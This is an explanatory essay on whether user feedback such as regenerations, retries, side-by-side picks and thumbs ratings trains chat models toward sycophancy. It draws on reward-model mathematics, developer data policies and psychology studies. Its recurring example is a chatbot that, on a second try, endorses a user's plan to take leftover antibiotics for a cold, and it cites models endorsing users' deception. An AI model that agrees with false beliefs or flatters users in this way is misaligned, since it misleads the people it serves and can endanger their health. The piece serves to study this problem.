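# Do regenerations and answer choices teach AI models to tell users what they want to hear?

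## What regenerations, retries and side-by-side picks record

Sycophancy, in research on AI language models, is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when accuracy or good judgement calls for something else. Chat services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini collect evidence of which answers users like when people rate an answer, choose between two, or press a button to get another one. Developers can use that evidence to train the next model or to decide which candidate model to release. If people tend to reject answers that contradict them, a model trained on those rejections could learn to stop contradicting them.

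A user with a cold might believe that antibiotics cure colds and ask a chatbot how many leftover amoxicillin tablets to take. The model answers that viruses cause colds and antibiotics don't work against them. The user presses the button for a new answer. This time the model goes along with the plan and suggests a dose, and the user closes the window. The service now has a record of the question, both answers and the request for a new answer, with no activity after the second answer. A developer turning this record into training data would most naturally mark the second answer as better, even though it is wrong.

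The two answers can differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random, as OpenAI explains in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*. A user who dislikes a correction therefore has some chance of getting an answer without it by asking again.

### From a preference to a trained model

Developers train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and each prediction slightly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good answers, written by people or by existing models. Preference training comes last and makes preferred kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's version, which uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals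 score them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI says it tries to reward answers that are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, among other things.

Developers have no formula for a good answer, so they train a second model, the reward model, on examples to estimate how good an answer is. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it described sampling several answers to a message and having paid trainers rank them. The basic unit of such data is the preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected.

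The reward model gives every answer $y$ to a message $x$ a score $r(x, y)$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a person prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

Training adjusts the scores so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. Suppose the reward model starts out giving the correction about antibiotics a score of 1.0 and the agreeing answer 0.2. It then predicts that the agreeing answer would win 31% of the time. If the record marks the agreeing answer as the winner, training pushes that score up and the correction's score down. One pair changes very little, but a large number of pairs that lean the same way will move the scores for that whole kind of answer. (Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the chat model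 on the pairs directly. They need the same pairs.)

The formula has no term for truth, so truth affects the result only if the people choosing prefer true answers. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, points out that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative shown, and that sometimes every answer in the comparison is wrong. Lambert also raises a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the answers, given the risk of sycophancy. A developer who pays people to compare answers can give the two jobs to different people, but ordinary users always judge answers to their own prompts, with their own beliefs at stake.

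### The signals

Some of these records are implicit feedback, a judgement that someone infers from what a user does. Others are explicit feedback, a judgement that the user gives when the service asks for one.

| Signal | What the user does | What a record of it can hold | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regeneration | Asks, usually by a button, for a new answer to the same message | The message, the old and new answers, the user's next action | Implicit |
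| "Better or worse?" question | Compares the new answer with the old one after a regeneration | The same, plus a verdict of better, worse or the same | Explicit |
| Retry | Sends the same request again as a new message, reworded or not | Both messages and both answers | Implicit |
| Side-by-side pick | Chooses between two answers shown together | The message, both answers, the choice | Explicit |
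| Public arena vote | Compares answers from two anonymous models on a public website | The same, plus the models' names, ties and rejections of both | Explicit |
| Thumbs rating | Approves or disapproves of a single answer | The conversation, the rating, any reason given | Explicit |
| Continued conversation | Carries on, says thanks, changes the subject or leaves | The later messages, or their absence | Implicit |

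For regenerations, the third column is an inference from how the feature works, since none of the big developers publishes the format of its regeneration logs. The regeneration button also varies. Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* describes a menu with the options "Try Again", "Add Details" and "More Concise". A click on "More Concise" shows what the user thought was wrong with the answer, but a click on "Try Again" doesn't.

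ChatGPT used to fill part of this gap by asking users who had regenerated an answer whether the new one was better, the same or worse. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) documents this question in the May 2023 interface. A reply of "better" turns a regeneration into a labelled preference pair. However, the question also appeared when the first attempt had failed and left nothing to compare, as Ibrahim complained on OpenAI's forum in *Enhancing ChatGPT Feedback Accuracy*. Of the 526 ChatGPT users Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed, 62.9% had given feedback after a regeneration and 76.0% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. These shares are surely too high for users in general, because the survey was aimed at people who had submitted feedback, recruited partly on forums for AI enthusiasts and relied on respondents' memories. The survey does show that feedback after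 a regeneration was not rare among engaged early users.

The interface has since changed. In *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, ZhurinovBeket noticed that older versions of an answer had vanished from the conversation. A reply in the thread confirmed that "Try again" now replaces the previous answer, whereas ChatGPT once kept the versions side by side. A user who prefers the new answer must therefore compare it with the old one from memory. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI keeps the overwritten answer in its logs.

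Retries are easier to study because they are ordinary messages, which researchers can find in large public collections. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. Users repeated a request with nothing new in 4.77% of messages. In another 26.51% they tried again with some refinement, clarification or complaint, and they expressed praise or satisfaction in only 1.25%. The categories do not exactly match the definition of a retry. A substantially rewritten request is counted as a "new request", so the 4.77% covers word-for-word repeats better than reworded ones.

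The sorting probably also contains many mistakes. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, count rephrasing as one of four types of negative feedback. They tested how well a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, could find feedback in conversations they had labelled by hand. It found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained any. GPT-4o with a different prompt may well do better, but its results shouldn't be trusted to two decimal places. These numbers are also about retries and don't measure how often people press a regenerate button.

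In a side-by-side pick, the user sees both answers and deliberately chooses one, but the record doesn't show whether the chosen answer is accurate. According to Google's *Feedback* policy, a vote in AI Studio, its site for developers, stores the conversation, the answers on offer, the one the user preferred, and technical details such as which model wrote it. The user may have checked the facts, or may have liked the tone, the length or the conclusion, and the record would be the same. In ChatGPT, users see the question "Which response do you prefer?" and a note that their choice will help to improve the service. In the forum thread *Stupid Feature*, a user objects to having had to choose between two answers that were both totally wrong. A developer who trains on that choice trains on a falsehood marked as preferred. If the user with the cold had seen both answers about antibiotics together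 and picked the second, the record would show that preference but not whether antibiotics work on colds.

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, collects the same kind of choice from the public. Visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote, and Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking. According to its *How It Works* page, Arena shares some of this feedback with model developers to help them build better models. Voters can also call a tie or reject both answers, which would have helped the complainant above. But Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a dataset of 128,287 such comparisons, loses some of that extra information by scoring "both bad" as zero, the same as a loss.

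A thumbs rating covers one answer and doesn't produce a pair by itself, but unlike a pick, it can include a reason. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* invites users to explain a "Bad response" by selecting a category or writing a comment. In 2023, ChatGPT's form had checkboxes based on whether an answer was helpful, honest and harmless. Feedback that asks about accuracy can improve accuracy. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that OpenAI used answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as non-factual, along with further labelled comparisons, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less prone to inventing facts than GPT-3.5. But the user has to know that the answer is wrong, and the user with the cold would have flagged the correction.

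Whether a user continues the conversation is the hardest signal to interpret. A follow-up question may mean that the answer was useful or that it was incomplete, and a user who leaves may be satisfied or fed up. Even open praise can mislead. Liu and colleagues examined the prompts behind positive feedback and found users praising models for going along with inappropriate requests.

### What the developers disclose

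OpenAI trains on conversations from individual users unless they opt out. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if a user who has opted out gives a thumbs up or down, the company may still train on the entire conversation. OpenAI has also confirmed using the ratings themselves as a reward signal in an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model, which it withdrew within days. According to its account of that update, OpenAI looks at side-by-side comparisons and "usage patterns" when it tests a nearly finished model on a small number of users, before deciding whether to launch it. A developer that releases whichever candidate users prefer is selecting for the qualities they prefer, even if it never trains on their choices.

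It is unclear whether OpenAI's policy on training models covers a click on the regenerate button. Its *US privacy policy*, updated in September 2026, says the company collects "the features you use and the actions you take", which would cover the click, and allows it to use personal data in general to improve and develop its services. But where the policy specifically mentions training models, it refers to "Content", which it defines as prompts, uploads and similar input. A retry is plainly Content because it is a prompt.

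Anthropic asks individual users for permission to train on their chats and coding sessions. According to its article *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user gives a thumbs rating, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may use the feedback to train models. A companion article states that Anthropic does not train on commercial customers' data by default, but thumbs ratings are again an exception. Neither article mentions requests for a new answer.

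Google's wording is the broadest. Its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the answers published with it, last updated in August 2026, list feedback and "product usage" among the activity Google saves when a user leaves the Keep Activity setting on. Google uses saved activity to train generative models, among other purposes. A regeneration presumably counts as product usage. If so, Google has reserved the right to train on it, but that doesn't mean it has done so. With the setting off, Google does not use future chats to improve its models unless the user submits feedback. It then collects up to the last 24 hours of chats as context.

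No public document shows that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains its models on regenerations, but none rules it out either. Privacy policies are a poor guide because lawyers write them to permit more than the company currently does. There is direct public evidence that thumbs ratings are used in training. For side-by-side picks, the evidence is fairly good for use in testing and weaker for use in training. Lambert notes that whether a company trains on its users' picks or only evaluates models with them depends on the application. Lambert also observes that professional workforces generate the preference data for the most popular models, so anything users' clicks contribute is in addition to a great deal of paid judgement.

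### What counts as sycophancy

The most popular definition of sycophancy, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, is a tendency to give answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. A broader definition that counted every agreeable answer would make the suspicion about user feedback true almost by definition. The narrower one works well for questions with a known answer, but it is less useful when someone shows the model a mediocre poem or a flawed business plan.

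Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a test that covers such cases. An answer is sycophantic only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- The user has given a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a view of themselves.
- The answer moves towards the cue. Leaving out a correction counts, as does proceeding as if a doubtful premise were true.
- The movement makes the answer worse as a guide to what is true or sensible, for example by dropping a needed caveat or a relevant alternative.

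The last condition matters most because it keeps the test from counting acceptable answers as failures. A model is being polite if it tells the user with the cold how miserable that sounds and then explains that antibiotics won't help. A model can also agree with a user who is right, and it should change its answer when the user produces better evidence. The broader test requires somebody to judge what a good answer would have contained, and so far Li and colleagues have tried it on only 48 items. The term "inappropriate agreement" is useful for single answers that fail the test by endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment that called for correction or qualification.

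The remaining explanation is plain error: a model may agree with a user that antibiotics cure colds because it would give anyone that answer. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) rule this out in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* by first asking each question neutrally and keeping only those the model answers correctly. If it answers 18 − 12 correctly when asked neutrally but agrees with a user who believes the result is 5, ignorance doesn't explain the agreement. Logs from a chat service rarely allow this check because they contain only the user's wording of the question, with no neutral version to compare.

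The same experiments suggest that the model itself represents these behaviours differently. Vennemeyer and colleagues looked for directions in the model's internal activity that corresponded to correct agreement, agreement with a false claim, and exaggerated praise. In the early layers of the network, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical (a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction), but by layer 25 they were nearly unrelated (0.07). The direction for praise stayed separate throughout. The researchers could strengthen or weaken each behaviour, with little effect on the others, by adding its direction to the model's activity. The main tests used simple arithmetic and factual questions rather than conversations about someone's health or marriage. Still, the results are a reason to be careful about using evidence on flattery to draw conclusions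 about agreement with false beliefs, or the reverse.

Researchers have not settled on a single measure of sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five main approaches, including giving the model a description of the user and asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Two studies that both report "sycophancy" may therefore have measured different things.

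### The argument, premise by premise

The suspicion that regenerations and picks teach models to please combines several claims. Each can hold for one signal and fail for another. For example, side-by-side picks might record a preference for agreement that is too noisy to detect in regenerations. If the first four claims are true of some signal that developers use, then users' choices can push a model towards agreeing. The fifth is needed to show that this is why today's models agree with users, because models also learn from books, websites, example answers and paid raters.

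1. Users reject unwelcome answers more often than welcome ones of equal accuracy. The condition of equal accuracy matters, since people also reject answers for being wrong.
2. The records preserve that difference. Whatever else makes people regenerate, retry or pick must not drown it out.
3. Reward models learn it, and so give an agreeing answer a higher score than a correction that deserves to win.
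4. Training enlarges it, so that a slight lean in users' choices becomes a marked habit in the model.
5. It explains a meaningful part of the sycophancy seen in models, over and above what they would have picked up from other sources.

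## Whether people prefer and keep looking for answers that agree with them

Decades before chatbots existed, psychologists were testing versions of the first premise, that people prefer and keep looking for answers that agree with them. Their experiments examined what people choose to read and when they stop looking for evidence. More recent experiments examined how people word questions to a chatbot and how they rate its answers. None recorded regenerations, so applying their results to clicks on "Try again" always requires inference.

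### Choosing what to read

Selective exposure is the tendency to choose information that supports what one already believes. In a typical experiment, people state an opinion or make a decision, then pick articles from a list of titles, half supporting their position and half contradicting it. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 such studies, with just under 8,000 participants in 300 separate groups. On average, people preferred the supportive material, with an effect size of d = 0.36.

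The statistic d is in standard deviations, so the preference is about a third as large as the ordinary spread in the data. Hart and colleagues also express it as odds of 1.92 to 1, which means that someone choosing between an article that agrees with them and one that doesn't would pick the agreeing one about 66% of the time. Albarracín told the University of Illinois News Bureau it was good news that people seek out the other side close to one time in three. If users favored agreement as strongly when choosing between equally accurate chatbot answers, a reward model that fitted their choices perfectly would score the agreeing answer 0.65 points higher on the Bradley–Terry scale.

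Results varied widely around the average, from −1.50 to 3.32 in individual groups. The table below lists some of the conditions that affected the results. Its last column converts d to a choice between two articles, as before.

| Condition | d | Chance of picking the agreeing article |
|---|---|---|
| Topic tied to the person's values | 0.51 | 72% |
| Topic not tied to their values | 0.24 | 61% |
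| Person scores as closed-minded | 0.69 | 78% |
| Person scores as open-minded | 0.11 | 55% |
| Low confidence in own view | 0.45 | 69% |
| High confidence in own view | 0.23 | 60% |
| Agreeing material comes from a poor source | 0.00 | 50% |
| Agreeing material more useful for the task | 0.54 | 73% |
| Contradicting material more useful for the task | −0.39 | 33% |

The last row matters most for the suspicion about chatbots because the preference reverses there. In some of these studies, participants expected to take part in a debate, so they wanted to know the other side's arguments. Only 11 of the 300 groups are in this row, but the reversal is about as large as the average preference for agreement.

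Hart and colleagues found that the preference for agreement was no weaker on issues that had consequences for the participant, such as a career choice or the risk of cancer from smoking, than on issues that had none (0.39 against 0.35). People apparently want unwelcome information only when it is obviously useful for something they are doing right now. The user with a cold has their health at stake, but it isn't clear that this would be enough to make them want an unwelcome answer.

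Another of their comparisons bears on regenerations, which often come just after an answer the user didn't like. People who had just read something that contradicted them had a stronger preference for material that agreed with them (0.27) than people who had just read something supportive (0.16). But their preference was no stronger than that of people who had read nothing beforehand (0.38), so a correction leaves the usual preference roughly unchanged.

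These results are limited evidence about how people use chatbots. University students made up 84% of the groups, and the median study dates from 1981. More importantly, participants mostly chose what to read from titles or summaries. A chatbot user who asks for another answer has usually read the first one, and the meta-analysis excluded studies of how much people like material they have already seen. It also provides little evidence about factual accuracy, since many of the topics were political or moral questions on which neither article was simply false.

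Users may sometimes prefer a reassuring answer to one that matches their belief. *When freedom of choice leads to bias* reports an experiment in which people faced a suggested threat to their health and then chose information about it. They favoured reassuring information, possibly even when it conflicted with their own opinion, although the researchers call this conclusion tentative. A user who is convinced that a mole is cancerous may still prefer to be told that it is probably nothing. In training data, this kind of reassurance would be as much of a problem as agreement, and it would be harder to spot because the user's message contains no stated belief to compare with the answer.

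### Deciding when to stop looking

Selective exposure concerns which source a person opens. A regeneration is more like going back to the same source, so the relevant idea is optional stopping, which means deciding when to stop gathering evidence based on what has been found so far. Statisticians worry about it because a researcher who checks the results after every few participants, and stops as soon as they look good, will find "significant" effects too often, even if every observation is recorded accurately.

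The forum essay *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* says people can stop looking too early because they like the conclusion they have reached, or keep looking because they don't. Its example of continuing is the statistician Ronald Fisher, a smoker, who thought it better to keep looking than to draw a conclusion about smoking and cancer. A user does both when they regenerate an answer that corrects them and then accept the first one that agrees with them.

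Ditto and Lopez's *Motivated Skepticism* (1992) reports the classic experiments on this. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* quotes a summary by the psychologist Dan Gilbert. Participants put saliva on a test strip, supposedly to find out whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Ditto and Lopez told some of them that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so everyone saw the same result, but it was bad news for the half who believed green meant they didn't have the deficiency.

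Participants who hoped for green waited much longer before accepting the result. They were also more likely to test again, and they rated the test as less accurate. In another experiment, participants turned over cards with unflattering information about a student's intelligence, and could stop once they reached a firm conclusion. They turned over many more cards if they liked the student than if they didn't.

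The strip experiment closely resembles a regeneration, since a person gets an unwelcome answer, doubts the instrument and runs it again. But the students may have had a more innocent reason to retest. Most students have good reason to think they don't have a dangerous deficiency, so a positive result is surprising as well as unwelcome, and it makes sense to check a surprising result.

The same applies to the user with a cold. Suppose that this user is 90% sure that antibiotics cure colds, and believes that the chatbot gets questions like this right 80% of the time. The chatbot answers that antibiotics don't work. By Bayes' rule, the user should now believe that they do work with probability

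$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.69$$

The user is less confident than before but still has reason to think the chatbot is probably mistaken, so asking again is reasonable. If the first answer had agreed, the user's confidence would have risen to 97%, leaving little reason to ask again. Someone who cares only about the truth but starts from a false belief will therefore question corrections more often than answers that agree with them.

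Honest doubt can produce the same pattern of rejected answers as vanity, so it is hard to infer users' motives from their behaviour. The problem with the training data remains, because Premise 1 is about which answers users reject, whatever their reasons. The motive matters more for how a developer could respond. A correction that comes with reasons or a trustworthy source can persuade an honest doubter. In the example, a second correction would bring the user's confidence down to 36%, if the user treats the two answers as independent. Somebody who simply wants permission to take the tablets would keep asking.

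In *Fishing for Good News*, Chen and Heese (2026) separated wanting an answer from doubting it. Their 496 participants, mostly students in Bonn, each chose between two options, one of which would take €4 from another participant. They didn't know which option was harmful, but they knew that one of the two had a 65% chance of being so. For about half of the participants, that option also paid a €1.25 bonus. The others were a control group and faced the same choice with no bonus.

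Before choosing, participants could draw as many balls as they liked from a virtual box for free. The box held 100 balls, of which 60 were white if the bonus option was harmless and 40 were white if it was harmful. A white ball was therefore good news for anyone who wanted to take the bonus without feeling guilty. After every draw, the screen showed the correct probability that each option was harmful, which left little room for participants to distrust or misread the evidence. The control group saw the same sort of evidence and started from the same probabilities, so any difference between the groups had to come from the money.

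Participants with a bonus at stake were 25% less likely than the control group to stop at any given draw when they had seen more bad news than good, and 15% more likely to stop when they had seen more good news than bad. The pattern was clearest among participants who had to draw at least one ball. After a single piece of good news, 21% of those with a bonus stopped immediately, compared with 3% of the control group. After a single piece of bad news, 7% of those with a bonus stopped, compared with 12% of the control group.

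This behaviour isn't always harmful. The bonus didn't significantly increase the share of participants who hurt someone else (32% against 27% in the control group). Chen and Heese estimate that the share would have been 38% if people with a bonus had gathered information the way the control group did. People who kept drawing after bad news often got more bad news, and some of them then chose not to hurt anyone.

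A chatbot user has less protection than people in the experiment, where the balls were independent evidence about a fact and the screen added all of them up. Repeated answers from one model share that model's mistakes, and nothing forces the user to weigh a correction once a friendlier answer has appeared. But the important result for premise 1 is the first one, that people search longer after unwelcome evidence because it is unwelcome, even when they have no reason to doubt it. This evidence comes from repeated draws of information in a laboratory, which is about as close to regenerating answers as the older psychology research gets.

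### Asking in a way that invites agreement

Leung and Urminsky (2025) found in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* that people who use a search engine or chatbot often get answers that confirm their opinions because of how they word the question. Across 21 studies with 9,906 participants, people's beliefs influenced their search terms. For example, someone who thinks coffee is bad for you is more likely to search for the risks of caffeine, and then finds pages about risks. Most people aren't trying to confirm their opinions when they search, or at least don't think they are.

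Search terms weakly but consistently reflect what people already believe. When participants wrote a search term on one of six topics, such as nuclear energy or future petrol prices, the correlation between their prior belief and the direction of the search term was between 0.13 and 0.24. Most search terms were neutral. When participants chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation rose to 0.34. Only 8% of them said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed, and excluding those people hardly changed the result.

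The wording of the query then affects what people believe. In the ChatGPT study, Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people an answer that GPT-3.5 had given to one of two opposite queries, for example "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Although the answers acknowledged the other side, the beliefs of people who saw answers to opposite queries differed by about half a standard deviation on nuclear energy, petrol prices and crime. The participants didn't choose the query, so the difference must come from the answers.

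In a study of 130 people searching for information on caffeine, prompting half of them to search again did not loosen the tie between their original and final beliefs. The correlation was 0.73 for this group and 0.58 for people who searched once, which is not a significant difference in a sample this small. This is only a rough parallel to a retry, because each person wrote both searches. The result suggests that people given a second try don't ask a more open question on their own.

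The narrow search effect complicates premise 1. A leading question can get an agreeing answer the first time, so the user never sees a correction to reject, and the conversation looks like a success. To the extent that this happens, a service's logs will contain agreeing answers that nobody compared with an alternative, and users' satisfaction with those answers doesn't show how they would have reacted to a correction.

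Some of Leung and Urminsky's other results count against the premise. They built two chatbots with ChatGPT and had 793 people ask about the effect of age on mental abilities. They told one chatbot to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to give a balanced view with several perspectives. The balanced answers shifted people's beliefs, but people rated them just as useful and relevant as the first chatbot's. The same was true when a search engine mixed broader results with the ones people had asked for. If users gave lower ratings to every answer that went beyond what they already thought, the broader answers should have scored lower.

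A balanced answer is a weak test, however, because it adds a perspective without telling anyone that they are wrong, and few people have strong feelings about caffeine. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) used the more contentious topics of universal health care, student debt and federal funding for "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. In the first experiment, 115 participants made at least three searches each and then wrote a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine and others used a chatbot, with or without links to its sources. All the systems drew on the same 47 documents, which the researchers chose to represent both sides about equally.

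The participants who used a chatbot asked more one-sided questions than those who used the search engine. In a second experiment, with 213 participants, the researchers gave the chatbot an opinion, and participants asked even more one-sided questions when it matched their own. This suggests a loop within a single conversation, in which agreeing answers encourage more leading questions, which make further agreeing answers more likely.

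In *Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions*, Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues (2025) report preliminary results from an experiment in which people were strongly biased towards their existing beliefs, but using an AI system did not significantly change that bias. Advice on how to prompt the system made no significant difference either. People may be about as biased whatever source of information they use, and chatbots may differ from other sources mainly in how readily they go along with that bias.

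### Rating a chatbot that agrees

In the experiments closest to thumbs ratings, people use a chatbot that agrees or disagrees with them, then say what they thought of it. Cheng and colleagues ran such experiments on personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in 2026. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did, including when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone.

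They then ran experiments with more than 1,600 people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which other people had judged them wrong, and read an AI response that either took their side or didn't. In another, participants talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives. Participants whose AI agreed with them were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

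This is good evidence for premise 1 as it applies to ratings. In the imagined disputes, the answers that people rated higher were arguably worse, since outside readers had sided against the user. The evidence is less direct for picks, because each participant saw only one kind of answer and never chose between the two. It also concerns moral judgement, and people might be more willing to accept correction on a fact, such as the boiling point of water, than on whether they treated someone badly.

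In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 participants, four political topics and four language models. People enjoyed chatbots that agreed with them more than ones that challenged them, and were more likely to choose to talk to the agreeing ones. Short conversations with an agreeing chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and made people rate their own intelligence and empathy higher relative to the average person's. Challenging chatbots made opinions less extreme and less certain.

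Participants in that work considered the agreeing chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones very biased. Users who are asked to reward objectivity may therefore sincerely reward agreement, and adding a "biased" checkbox to the feedback form wouldn't help. More encouragingly, when Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation, the facts accounted for the more extreme opinions and the validation for the enjoyment. So a chatbot may be able to keep much of what users like by being warm toward them while giving both sides of the facts.

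The comparison probably overstates how strongly users would react to an ordinary correction. A chatbot instructed to challenge someone's politics is unusually argumentative, and people could dislike its manner as well as its message. A polite note that antibiotics don't work on viruses is much milder. Rating a whole conversation also differs from regenerating a single answer, which takes a few seconds and which users may do only out of curiosity.

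### Users who want to be corrected

Plenty of users complain about flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, all from the second half of 2025. Many users found the constant praise irritating and wished the model would just answer the question. Others had more serious worries. One user with health anxiety said ChatGPT fed the anxiety by providing illness statistics on request.

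Some of these users ran their own tests. A startup founder proposed deliberately weak business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and it approved of them. Others pretended to be a different person, put the same question to a rival model or framed a question differently to see whether the answer flipped. This second group asked again because they distrusted an answer that agreed with them, so a developer who read every retry as a wish for more agreement would conclude the opposite of what they meant.

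Noshin and colleagues searched for posts with words related to sycophancy, so their collection is weak evidence of how common such users are. Using word lists, they estimated that about 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern. Other people valued the affirmation, including some who were dealing with trauma or isolation and had few others to turn to. Even people who discuss flattery online therefore differ on whether they want it.

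Disliking flattery also does not mean preferring correction. The phrases that annoyed these users, such as praise for a "beautiful" question, are easy to recognise. Agreement with a false premise is much harder to notice, particularly for someone who believes the premise. Rathje and colleagues' participants, who took agreement for a lack of bias, presumably would not have complained about it on Reddit. A model trained on the complaints might stop complimenting users but keep agreeing with them.

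Users judge answers best when their work exposes mistakes quickly. A programmer may be sure that a crash comes from the database, and a chatbot may agree and rewrite the database query. If the program crashes again a minute later, the programmer will reject that answer and welcome a different explanation. This fits Hart and colleagues' finding that people prefer information that contradicts their views when it is useful for the task at hand. Regenerations and retries from such conversations could well teach a model to be more accurate.

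Even in programming, this works only for errors that show up soon. If the chatbot approves a design that will become unmanageable in a year, the user will have left a record of satisfaction long before finding out. Experience can also mislead the user with the cold. Colds usually go away by themselves within a week or two, so a user who takes the leftover amoxicillin will probably get better and conclude that the second answer was right.

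## What a regeneration says about the answer it replaces

People regenerate because the first answer was wrong, too long, in the wrong style or missing, because the model refused, or because they want several versions to choose from. Sometimes they regenerate because they didn't like what the answer told them. Premise 2 holds only if this last reason still shows up in the records among the others.

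No published study appears to sort regenerations by the user's reason or by whether the replaced answer was accurate. The closest evidence is forum complaints, people's accounts of answers that disappointed them, and retries and other typed messages in public collections of conversations. Arithmetic can partly fill this gap by showing how much of a preference for agreement would remain if people also regenerated answers for other reasons.

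### Why people ask again

Some regenerations give no information about the first answer because there wasn't one. Ibrahim was not the only user to complain that ChatGPT asked for a comparison in such cases. In *Extend*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user who regularly regenerated GPT-4 answers because of server problems asked for an "other" option. In *Reinforcement learning by feedback improvement suggestion*, a developer pointed out that after a network error, people might think the question was about speed. Someone who answers "better" because the second attempt loaded has compared an answer with an error message. Developers can filter out such cases fairly easily because the system records failed responses.

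A regeneration is harder to interpret when the user interrupted the answer. Cloudscape's *Response regeneration*, a guide for chat interface designers, applies the same process to finished answers and to answers that the user stopped partway through. A user who stops an answer after two sentences and regenerates it has rejected it without seeing the rest, and may not have reached the part that would have corrected them.

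The guide also describes regeneration as a way to explore alternatives. In the forum thread *The 'Regenerate' button has disappeared*, a paying ChatGPT user wanted the button back because it took several attempts to get the perfect text. People who use the button this way may have nothing against the earlier versions. But the labelling instructions in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) define a regeneration request as a request to redo an "unsatisfactory" output, which doesn't fit a user who liked one poem and wants another.

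The closest thing to a count of reasons is a survey about GPT-3.5. For *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked people to pick answers that had dissatisfied them from their recent conversations and choose the reasons from a list. The final dataset covers 377 answers from 94 users. The most common complaint was that ChatGPT had misunderstood what the user wanted (32% of complaints). Answers that were too general or unoriginal came next (21%), followed by problems with format, length or tone (20%) and inaccuracy (16%). Refusals accounted for only 5%. Users rated inaccuracy the most serious problem, at 6.5 out of 10 on average.

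The list had no option for an answer that was accurate but unwelcome. The user with a cold would presumably have chosen "inaccurate", since that is what they believed. The 16% is therefore the share of complaints in which users thought the answer was inaccurate, and it may include some corrections that were right. Kim and colleagues removed a few complaints they found unconvincing, but this makes the dataset even less useful for finding people who reject true answers.

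Only 9% of dissatisfied users' reactions in the survey were retries in a broad sense, such as repeating the request or asking for "another". In 38% of cases users explained more precisely what they wanted, in 34% they did nothing about the problem, and in 15% they pointed out or queried an error. When the complaint was about accuracy, they tended to point out the error. People who knew little about language models relied on repetition more than those who knew a lot (15% against 6%), and rated it less effective. Clicking a button takes less effort than typing a complaint, so the shares for regenerations could be quite different.

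In a newer study, *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people chatted with one of 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, about tasks of their own choosing. As they chatted, they privately noted why they sent messages and what they thought of the answers. Retries and revisions of an earlier request made up 2.9% of their messages. Participants mostly carried on with the task even after a disappointing answer. Their private notes contained about 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction, compared with only about 450 in their messages.

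One participant, a beginner in music, asked how to learn to play classical and jazz pieces within a month. The assistant explained that this was unrealistic. The participant wrote in the private note that they liked the realism but thought the answers had too many bullet points. If this person had pressed "Try again", the log would have appeared to show a user rejecting a correction, when the complaint was about formatting.

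A developer could ask another model to guess the missing reasons. Jin and colleagues tried this with three leading models, giving them the conversation and, where there was one, the user's next message. The models' guesses about users' reactions scored 2.5 out of 5 for similarity to what users had written, where 2 meant minimal overlap and 3 a partial match. Guessing after a regeneration should be harder, because the user hasn't typed anything new. The study also can't show how often users objected to factual claims, because its categories for negative reactions cover relevance, presentation and scope but not accuracy.

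### An invented example

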